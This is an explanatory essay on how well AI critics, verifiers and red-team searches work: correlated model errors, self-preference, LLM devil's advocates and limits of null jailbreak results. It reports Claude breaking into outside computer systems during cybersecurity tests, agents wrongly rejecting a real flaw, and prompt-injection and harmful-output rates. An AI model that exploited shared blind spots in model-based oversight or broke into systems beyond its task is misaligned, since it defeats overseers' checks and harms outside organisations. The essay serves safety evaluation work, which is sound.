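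The ten critics shared a mistaken assumption, so their agreement was little stronger evidence than a single endorsement. If each had an independent 10% chance of endorsing a flaw that wasn't there, all ten would do so only once in 10 billion cases.

Agents also unanimously rejected a flaw that proved to be real, in lcms2, a library that manages colour in images. They thought it not worth reporting because triggering it seemed to require a file of at least 174 megabytes, which an attacker had no plausible way to deliver. Another agent, assigned to search for other ways to trigger the flaw, found that a 4.8-kilobyte file was enough. The flaw now has a CVE entry only because a person overrode the agents' verdict.

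These cases are more informative than the 79% figure. One person with expertise in the field ran the whole campaign, worked out the final method along the way, and fitted the earlier results to it afterwards. Agarwal did not remove parts of the process one at a time to see what each contributed. Agarwal also did not measure recall, so the agents may have rejected other real flaws. Results also depended on the target. About 15 agents found two CVE-listed flaws in libfuse, a file-system library, while more than 80 found none in the Chrome browser.

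### Comparing the remedies

To reduce false reports, developers can have a second critic challenge the first, limit the number of reports, or require a test. The next table shows each remedy applied to the critic that reported 45 real faults and 95 false ones. The rates for the remedies are made up for illustration.

| Remedy | Real faults reported | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 95 | 32% |
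| Second critic that rejects 80% of false alarms and 10% of real faults | 40.5 | 19 | 68% |
| Limit of 20 reports, chosen at random | 6.4 | 13.6 | 32% |
| Required test that 70% of real faults and 2% of false alarms pass | 31.5 | 1.9 | 94% |

A second critic takes few resources to run and can review anything, including an essay. But a model told to disprove claims may invent refutations, much as a model told to find faults invents them. Agarwal's advocates are meant to counter this, though they did not keep the lcms2 finding from being rejected. Opponents may be more useful for correcting exaggeration, since in eight of nine cases they lowered the severity that Agarwal's other agents had assigned.

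A limit on reports saves the reader time, but it raises precision only if the critic can rank its reports by how likely they are to be right. Even with a perfect ranking, a limit of 20 would leave out 25 of the 45 real faults. Such a limit makes most sense when the reader would stop after 20 reports anyway. A penalty for false alarms is more flexible, because a critic that has found many real faults can still report them all.

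Tests give the strongest protection against false objections where they are possible. Jin and Chen ran tests on both the original program and the critic's proposed fix. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed, they overturned the objection. On HumanEval, this reduced the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%. Missed faults rose slightly for most models, from zero to 1.8% for GPT-4o. However, the tests included the ones that came with the tasks, and a developer who has tests that good could find most of the bugs by running them without a critic. In ordinary work, the critic would usually have to write the test itself.

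A test can also be wrong. One of Agarwal's agents wrote a program to demonstrate a leak in wolfSSL, another encryption library, but the program had detected a value it had computed itself. Running the same test on a version without the alleged fault is a simple way to catch such mistakes. Requiring a test excludes real faults that the critic can't demonstrate, which is why the last row of the table shows fewer real faults than the second critic reports.

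Even a valid test may not show whether a fault matters. Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 findings with programs to reproduce them, but maintainers still spent days deciding that 36 were ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

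## Do models miss the same faults?

A second critic can catch faults that the first misses, but language models often make the same mistakes. When two critics each miss 20% of faults, 4% will get past both if their mistakes are independent, and more if they tend to miss the same ones.

### Two reviewers

Suppose that two reviewers each miss a fault with probability p, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both always miss the same faults. The probability that both miss a fault is

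p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared blind spots. When p is 0.2, the formula gives these results.

| Correlation ρ | Faults both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Even a modest correlation of 0.25 doubles the share of faults that both reviewers miss, from 4% to 8%. The second reviewer is still worth having, since one reviewer alone misses 20%, but it gives less assurance than multiplying the miss rates would suggest. For reviewers with different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

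### How alike are models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but these gaps are large.

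Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more on wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, each factor added about seven percentage points to the agreement rate. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

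These shared errors distort grading when one model's answers serve as the answer key. When the researchers graded this way, they overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the key, because a wrong answer counted as right if both models gave it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar conclusions with a different measure. Simple agreement is misleading, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

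(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. With ten options per question, it is 81.1% for the two models above. If they agree on 90.6% of questions, their CAPA is 0.5, halfway between chance and complete agreement. Unlike an older measure, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

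Nine models then marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks (average correlation 0.84). Accuracy explains some of this, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

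Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, models will share more blind spots just as their work becomes too hard for people to check. The evidence comes only from multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. The researchers could not establish why the mistakes converge, but harder questions explained little of the trend.

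### Adding more reviewers

A larger panel helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the effective number of independent votes among n models is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation. For this panel, it gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

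When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these errors may be defensible. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models provided the equivalent of only 2.7 independent votes.

Developers can also run a checker repeatedly and accept an answer only if it passes every time. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how much correlation between the checks weakens this method. Suppose that half of all answers are wrong, and each check passes all of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. A wrong answer that has passed four checks is usually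 one that the checker tends to miss, so a fifth check is unlikely to catch it.

Some errors may pass every check. If the checker can never catch 10% of the wrong answers, at least 9% of the accepted answers in this example will be wrong, no matter how many times it checks. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so it shows how correlation can undermine repeated checks, but not how large the effect is for any real checker.

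### Claims that cannot both be true

Measuring shared mistakes normally requires an answer key. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a way to detect some shared mistakes without one. The method pairs each claim with its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two models each accept both, they must have made the same mistake. The share of pairs where this happens is the "consistency floor", a minimum for how often the two models accept the same false claim.

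The method cannot detect every shared mistake, because a model can also reject the true claim and accept the false one, which makes its answers consistent but wrong. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The floor is 6%, and the other 4 mistakes look like agreement on the truth.

The study covered 15 downloadable models from five families on five datasets, which gave 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset. On the three harder datasets that allowed opposite claims, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair both accepted was false. The floor on this share was only 2% to 11%. On simple factual statements, less than 3% of what both accepted was false.

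The researchers also tested whether probes help. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The table shows how often two models both accepted a false claim, judged by their answers and by their probes, after an adjustment that made both methods accept the same number of claims overall.

| What the reviewer reads | Overlap expected by chance | Extra overlap from correlation | Total |
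|---|---|---|---|
| The models' answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes of their internal activity | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first column, which means the probes were more accurate but not more independent. Their errors had a correlation of 0.28, against 0.25 for the answers, a difference that could be due to chance. The probes also contradicted themselves less often, so the consistency floor certified less of their shared error. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they had learned from labelled examples, while the models had to answer yes or no without any reasoning.

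Mixing model families had a similarly limited effect. It lowered the correlation (ρ) between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula for two reviewers shows why lowering the correlation has a limited effect. If both reviewers miss 20% of faults, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving their miss rates while keeping ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

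Individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking that the two come from different companies.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find false claims among those that both probes accepted. When the detector ranked claims from familiar datasets by how suspicious they were, 31% to 48% of the top tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. A detector that read only one of the models worked just as well, and a more accurate probe trained only to recognise truth worked better. On unfamiliar datasets the detector was much less reliable, and sometimes worse than chance.

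### When a model reviews its own work

An author and reviewer should share the most blind spots when they are the same model. Many studies have reported that models overrate their own writing, a bias called self-preference. But a model may overrate its own wrong answer because it can't judge answers to that question, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how strongly a judge favoured its own wrong answers with how strongly it favoured other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

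Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. The rest would have occurred no matter who wrote the answer, so hiding the author's name wouldn't remove it. Some real bias remained, especially in larger models. On a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own wrong answers 23 percentage points more than other models' wrong answers.

Reviewing code in the same conversation where it was written can also bias a model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code they had just written, both in the original conversation and in a new one. They measured how well the ratings separated working code from broken code, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 in a new conversation and 0.89 to 0.92 in the original one. In one test on insecure code, models were five times as likely to approve it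 in the original conversation. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference, and more reasoning did not reliably help.

### What adversarial training might change

Training could make a critic report more faults without making it better at detecting them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of the mistakes in their own output that they would correct if a user showed them. Inserting a word such as "but" or "however" after the mistake led them to correct more, so they could evidently already recognise these mistakes.

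Training also appears to improve detection. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models that practised checking their own solutions became much more accurate at it and also got better at checking other models' solutions. Training models only to solve problems had little effect on how well they checked solutions.

Training one reviewer to catch more faults doesn't guarantee that fewer get past both. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and both miss 8%. A developer then trains one of them until it misses only 10%. If the correlation between their misses stays at 0.25, the share that both miss falls to 5%. But if the trained reviewer only learned to catch faults that the other already caught, both still miss 8%, and the correlation rises to 0.5. The trained reviewer's recall rises from 80% to 90% in either case, so the developer can't tell from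 recall alone whether the share that both miss has fallen.

The second outcome is a real risk because training rewards a critic only for faults that a judge, a test or a person detects. If the judge is a related model, it may reject a correct report of a fault that it can't detect itself. Planted bugs reduce this problem but cover only the kinds of bug that people think to plant. Attackers have an advantage because an attack can expose a weakness that nobody predicted, as long as the judge recognises the resulting harm.

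Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that after reinforcement learning on reasoning, Qwen models accepted more of their own wrong solutions but became better at checking solutions from other model families. This training was not adversarial, so to find out what adversarial training does, researchers would have to compare the faults that both the critic and the author model miss before and after the critic is trained.

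### Choosing a different kind of check

Lu and colleagues provide the best evidence for using a checker from another model family. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more often a solution was right if the checker had accepted it. The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other families. Checkers accepted more wrong solutions when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking.

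This seems to conflict with the small benefit that Gorbett and colleagues found, possibly because their models judged fixed claims, while Lu and colleagues' models checked solutions that other models had written, where similarity within a model family may matter more. Kohli's results also suggest that using models from different developers doesn't guarantee different errors, since the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies.

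The second model also has to be good enough. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), Mistral-7B's uncertainty about the answers of a much weaker model, OLMo-7B, separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.88 on the same scale as before. OLMo's own uncertainty scored 0.77. But on the answers of Qwen-7B, which was nearly as accurate as Mistral, Mistral's uncertainty scored 0.67 and Qwen's own scored 0.82.

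Starting a fresh conversation costs less than using a second model, and the results on self-attribution are a good reason to do it, but more direct evidence is weak. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A review in a new session had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not clearly worse than the review in a new session. Song withdrew earlier, stronger claims after excluding a run whose records could not be verified. According to *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), extra rounds of fresh review were no better than one. A new conversation can remove the influence of the old one, but the model still has the same knowledge and gaps.

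Tools can supply information that the model lacks. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that models correct themselves effectively in tasks where reliable outside feedback is available. In Agarwal's OpenSSL case, running the code refuted a claim that ten agents had endorsed. A compiler is not trained on the same text as the reviewers, so its output is unlikely to reflect their mistaken assumptions. However, a model usually decides what to test, and if it has picked up the author's misreading of the task, it may test for the wrong thing.

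People may also be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that a human panel provides four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models provide. However, the same people's majority defined the right answers, which probably favours the human panel.

The best remedy depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that having models check answers helped most in mathematics and logic, where the checker can work through the solution itself, and least on factual questions, where it has to know the answer already. If two models learned the same falsehood, checking a reliable source will help more than asking a third model.

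## Can a model stress-test a plan that has no answer key?

Developers can run a program on test inputs or check a maths answer against the right one, but nobody can run a company's strategy repeatedly to see how often it fails. Most policies and research designs are no easier to test. Models can still criticise such work, and some of their criticism of research papers is good. There is much less evidence that groups make better decisions after hearing from a model, partly because most experiments on this had no way to tell whether a decision was right.

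### Substitutes for an answer key

A computer can check a critic's claim that a program fails on a certain input, but developers need another way to score a claim that a new bus route will attract too few passengers.

Developers could ask experts to rate the model's criticism of a plan. This is easy to arrange, but the ratings would have the same weaknesses as ratings of code reviews. To address them, developers could adapt OpenAI's method of planting bugs by removing a necessary step from a sound plan and telling the raters what is missing. This would cover only the flaws that somebody thinks to plant.

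A plan's eventual outcome is closer to the truth, but it is slow to arrive and noisy. A sound plan can fail through bad luck, and a plan's author who heeds a warning may prevent the failure that would have proved it right. If 50% of the plans a critic objects to eventually fail, compared with 30% of the plans it approves, researchers would have to follow about 90 plans of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, they would know only that the objections were informative on the whole, but training requires a score for each objection.

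Developers could train a critic on research papers by hiding each paper's limitations section and rewarding the critic for working out what it contained. However, *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), which introduces a system for criticising papers, cites an analysis of a 2023 machine learning conference in which authors left out 73% of the weaknesses that reviewers identified. A critic trained on these sections would mostly learn to find faults that authors already know about and are willing to admit.

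A checklist is probably the easiest substitute for an answer key, since another model can confirm that the critic has addressed every item. But the critic can address an item without finding the fault, and the plan's worst flaw may not be on the list.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

People had to criticise plans without an answer key long before language models existed, and groups are often bad at it. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis studied foreign policy disasters and groupthink, the tendency of a group to let its desire for agreement override its judgement of the alternatives. A traditional remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. The Catholic Church introduced the role in 1587 to make the case against candidates for sainthood.

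The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent and tested this in two experiments, which Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) recounts. In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. All the participants favoured a low amount. Each then saw two others agree and, in some groups, a third argue for a high amount. The researchers had scripted these messages, so the only difference between the groups with a dissenter was whether participants believed the dissenter was sincere or had been asked by the experimenter to disagree.

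Participants who faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held, the opposite of what the technique is meant to do.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured the number and quality of solutions that people proposed to a management problem. One of the devil's advocates argued for a position that everyone knew they really held, using the same script as the sincere dissenter. Even so, only the sincere dissenter led people to propose more solutions and more creative ones. The experimenter's request to play devil's advocate was apparently enough to remove the benefit.

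Nemeth's explanation is that people treat someone playing a part differently because they can't hope to change that person's mind and don't have to consider that they might be wrong themselves. A sincere dissenter can also help without being right. Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that one person's challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to disagree, even if the challenger is mistaken.

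These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, so they don't prove that sincere dissent leads to better decisions. Some evidence also favours the assigned role. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. A devil's advocate made groups less likely to persist with losing choices when their members had started with different preferences. The role may work best when it helps people express a disagreement that already exists.

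A model told to criticise is always in the position of the assigned advocate. If it objects to every plan, only its reasons can be useful. The same is true of a critic that adversarial training has taught to object to everything.

Developers could make a model's dissent more informative by asking for its assessment before assigning it a side, and by letting it approve the plan. Nemeth's results suggest listeners would also have to believe the model was free to approve. But her participants thought they were dealing with people, and may react differently to a machine.

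### Models as devil's advocates

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) hoped that a language model could play devil's advocate so that no group member had to risk being disliked. That is a real advantage. They also hoped the model would offer genuine opposing views, which is less convincing because their instructions told it which side to oppose.

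The researchers recruited 350 people, who worked in 120 groups of two or three. Each group read profiles of real defendants and predicted whether each one would reoffend within two years. This task did have an answer key, because the researchers knew who had reoffended. The groups also saw predictions from a simple AI program called RiskComp. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous offences out of its training data, and it was only 48% accurate for such defendants, compared with 66% overall.

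Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one that ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority. It either asked a few critical questions at the start or took part in the whole discussion.

Of the four advocates, only the one that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, probably no more than about 7 percentage points, and the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.047). If none of the advocates had an effect and the four comparisons were independent, at least one would still look this good about 17% of the time. The improvement came mainly from ordinary cases, not from the defendants on whom RiskComp was least reliable. The advocate had no information about RiskComp's training data, so nothing in particular would have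 led it to object more strongly in those defendants' cases.

The groups with the most successful advocate rated their own performance lowest. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made people uncomfortable even as it improved their decisions. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether an advocate helps, but later experiments relied heavily on it because their tasks had no right answers.

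Lee, Kim and colleagues studied groups with unequal power in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025). They divided 48 people into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose an employee to promote in one task and a contractor to hire in the other. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. The junior also believed the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. In one of the two tasks, GPT-4o joined the chat and posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

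With the model present, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 out of 7, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Participants didn't feel significantly safer about speaking up. The study had no objective measure of whether the decisions were better.

The model may also have become less useful over time. One senior said it worked as a trigger at first, but they increasingly tended to ignore it. This is a single interview remark, not a measured decline. But some of Chiang and colleagues' participants also gave up on an advocate that kept repeating itself, and one wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." The newer system already had a component to block repeated arguments, so repetition may not be the only reason people lose interest.

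*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), by the same group of researchers, also proposes a way for juniors to dissent without being identified. A junior sends an objection privately to the model, which rewords it and posts it as its own. The paper did not test this in an experiment.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 participants in 24 groups. Every group completed one task without the model. In the other task, half of the groups had a model that posted only its own counterarguments, and half had one that also passed on the junior's private messages. The table gives juniors' average ratings out of 7.

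| | Counterarguments only | With private messages |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 5.08 | 3.25 |
| Psychological safety | 4.08 | 3.17 |

Psychological safety means feeling able to disagree without being punished for it. The private channel was meant to protect juniors, but it made them feel less safe than they did without the model, when they rated their psychological safety 4.25. Juniors who used the channel typed somewhat more, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

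The interviews suggest that the channel failed because its messages came from an AI. Seniors admitted to ignoring them for that reason, and juniors saw their own arguments dismissed by the group. This is consistent with Nemeth's findings, since the system presented sincere objections as the output of a machine whose job was to object.

About 80% of final decisions followed the seniors' preference, and the model's counterarguments did little to change this. Since neither task had a right answer, it isn't clear that the groups should have listened to the junior more often. Only 12 juniors tried the private channel. The 12 groups that saw only counterarguments appear to be the ones from the 2025 experiment, because the averages match and some of the quotations are nearly identical. The two studies therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence that counterarguments raise satisfaction.

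### Finding what a paper leaves out

Research papers are easier to study than business plans because other scientists publish criticisms of them. *Tree-of-Concerns* uses these criticisms to test how well models find limitations that authors have failed to mention. Its critics are copies of Claude Opus 4.6 with different instructions and no special training.

Five copies act as skeptics, each checking one thing: the scope of the claims, the methods, the theory, whether others could reproduce the work, or fairness to different groups of people. A skeptic raises a concern and supports it with a quotation. Another copy replies on the authors' behalf, and the skeptic either withdraws the concern or revises it. A moderator then rules on whether the concern is valid and can request up to two more specific ones. Finally, a panel reviews every surviving concern and can reject it or change its category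 or severity.

One of the papers describes DDSP, a method for generating sound. The scope skeptic objected that the paper promised broad applicability but tested only a singing voice and instruments playing one note at a time. The more specific follow-up was that the method assumes roughly harmonic sounds, which excludes drums and several notes played at once. A reader could test this second criticism by trying the method on a drum recording.

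The researchers collected 1,905 unacknowledged limitations of 414 papers, about half from peer reviews and half from later papers that cited the work. They tested several systems on 100 of the papers. Coverage in the table is the share of recorded limitations that appear among a system's first ten criticisms, and precision is the share of criticisms that match a recorded limitation.

| System | Coverage | Precision | Cost per paper |
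|---|---|---|---|
| One plain request for limitations | 18.6% | 14.4% | $0.05 |
| A reviewer working through 20 fixed questions | 14.5% | 11.7% | $2.10 |
| One skeptic reasoning step by step | 32.6% | 22.5% | $0.08 |
| *Tree-of-Concerns* | 36.1% | 40.3% | $2.40 |

The full system found only slightly more of the recorded limitations than one careful skeptic did, at 30 times the cost. Its main advantage was precision, which matters to a reader who has to check every criticism.

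The system with 20 questions is a checklist. Some of its questions concern grammar, novelty and missing citations, which the benchmark excludes, so its poor result doesn't necessarily count against checklists. The system could still be useful to someone reviewing a whole paper.

The researchers examined 50 recorded limitations that every system had missed. Of these, 42% required knowledge of later work, which a system could not get from the paper alone. Another 30% required combining information from several sections, and 28% involved subtle statistics. Another drawback of using later outcomes as an answer key is therefore that it penalises a critic for not knowing about later work.

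### Scoring against an incomplete list

About 60% of the criticisms didn't match the list (a precision of 40.3%), but a criticism can fail to match without being wrong, so the researchers classified 100 of the unmatched ones by hand. They judged 40 to be real limitations described more specifically than in the list, and 27 to be plausible limitations that nobody had recorded. Another 20 repeated something the authors had already admitted, and only 13 were wrong, for example because they cited invented numbers.

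If those 100 are typical, the system's precision depends mostly on what counts as a correct criticism.

| What counts as correct | Approximate precision |
|---|---|
| Matches a recorded limitation | 40% |
| Also real limitations that are too specific to match | 64% |
| Also plausible limitations that nobody recorded | 80% |
| Also limitations the authors had already admitted | 92% |

The true figure is probably well above 40%, but the higher estimates come from people who acknowledge that they were judging their own system. They had to decide whether 27 criticisms with no outside support were plausible, and a stricter judge might have accepted far fewer. The list may also contain false alarms, since reviewers make mistakes. Two independent evaluators audited 100 of its entries, but they checked how faithfully each entry reported its source and whether the authors had admitted the limitation,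 not whether the criticism was right.

An incomplete list would do more damage as a training reward than as a test. A critic would learn to describe faults as broadly as reviewers usually do, because a more specific criticism might not match anything on the list. In an experiment with *Tree-of-Concerns*, letting the moderator ask for another round of more specific concerns raised coverage by only 1.3 points and lowered precision from 40.3% to 22.1%. Some of the extra criticisms were repetitive, but others may have been good ones that were narrower than anything on the list.

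The critic would also learn to share reviewers' blind spots. Fairness accounts for 18.5% of the system's criticisms but only 0.9% of the recorded limitations. The researchers think reviewers neglect the subject. That may be true, but a skeptic told to look for unfairness may also find it too readily, and the list of recorded limitations can't show which explanation is right.

Ratings avoid some of these problems. Two people and two language models rated a sample of criticisms without knowing which system had produced them. They gave *Tree-of-Concerns* 4.3 out of 5 for validity and the single skeptic 3.5. One of the raters was a newer Claude model, which might share the critics' mistakes, but the people and the models mostly agreed.

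The system's internal panel rejected only 2 of 908 concerns, even though the later check implies that about 8% of the final criticisms were wrong and another 12% repeated what the authors had said. The experiment didn't test whether the criticisms helped a reviewer judge a paper better or an author improve one.

### From a generic objection to a testable one

A critic can partly make up for the missing answer key by stating its criticism in a form that somebody can check. Suppose a clinic receives 400 patient messages a day and has this plan: "An AI model will draft every reply, and a nurse will approve each draft before it goes out. This will save time without reducing safety."

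A generic criticism would be that the plan underestimates the risks of AI and needs stronger oversight. This could be true, but it would apply equally well to many other plans and wouldn't help the clinic decide what to change. An expert might still rate the criticism highly because it contains nothing to disagree with.

A better criticism names an assumption, a test and a consequence:

- **Assumption:** The plan depends on nurses noticing dangerous mistakes in drafts that are usually fine.
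- **Test:** Before the launch, run a trial in which no reply reaches a patient. Hide 40 drafts with a known dangerous mistake among 1,000 ordinary ones, and count how many the nurses approve.
- **Consequence:** If they approve 10 of the 40, they miss a quarter of such mistakes. If 2% of real drafts contain one, that is 8 a day, and about two patients a day will receive dangerous advice.

The clinic can now respond to a specific criticism. It might argue that the real error rate is far below 2%, or run the trial to see whether the nurses catch all 40. If they miss any, it could require a nurse to write the reply whenever a patient mentions medication. The criticism is useful even if the assumption is correct, because the clinic will then have a better reason to trust its plan.

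The trial could also provide a reward for training the critic. If the critic predicts that nurses will approve at least five of the flawed drafts, the result shows whether it was right, and nobody has to judge how persuasive it sounded. Elasky and colleagues similarly proposed rewarding code critics for tests that could prove them wrong. But such trials cost much more than running a program, so a developer could afford few of them. A critic rewarded only for tested predictions would also learn to ignore assumptions that nobody can test in advance, such as how a competitor will respond to a price cut.

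## What does it show when a red-team model finds nothing?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The company still gave the model a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks. This was sensible, because a search that finds nothing is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have found a weakness if one existed.

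Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. For example, suppose half of all new models have a serious weakness, and a developer's attacker finds it 60% of the time. Of 100 models, 50 have a weakness, and the attacker misses it in 20. It also finds nothing in the 50 models without one, so 20 of the 70 models in which it finds nothing (29%) are weak. With an attacker that finds 95% of weaknesses, the figure would be 5%. With one that finds 10%, it would be 47%, so the search would have been almost pointless, since 50% of models were weak to begin with.

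### Testing the search

Developers rarely know how many weaknesses their attacker misses, but they can estimate this by checking whether it finds the ones they already know about. Anthropic did something similar when it looked for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted search turned up about 141,000 relevant transcripts, in which the company found three incidents. While collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff noticed that the search had overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

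Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that stage flagged. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents makes the second result more convincing than the first, but four cases is a small test. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. The known incidents may also be easier to find than any that remain.

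A stronger attacker can also show that an earlier search was too weak. 智东西 reports that outside experts failed to break some of Anthropic's tests based on the Firefox browser and ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but that Anvil broke all of them. The experts' failure reflected the limits of their search more than the strength of the safeguards.

### What a run of failed attacks rules out

If an attacker makes n independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate is probably below about 3/n. For large n, a success rate of 3/n would produce n failures in a row only about 5% of the time, since (1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.05. After 3,000 failures, a developer can be fairly confident that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require three million attempts, all of them failures.

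The limit applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. If the attacker used only English, the limit doesn't cover attacks in other languages. The attempts must also be independent, and often they aren't. If 3,000 attempts consist of 100 versions of each of 30 ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the attacker has made only 30 independent attempts, and the limit is about 10%.

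According to OpenAI, when GPT-Red tries direct prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol, just 0.05% of them work. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would still have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

The 0.05% is also an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, and some classes of attack can succeed much more often than the average. OpenAI gives the success rate of one class only as "below 10%". If one attempt in 200 used a class that works 10% of the time and every other attempt failed, the average would be 0.05%, but someone who used only that class would have about a 65% chance of success within ten attempts.

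The same request can also fail many times before it works, because a language model picks its words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to disguise them. When the models gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

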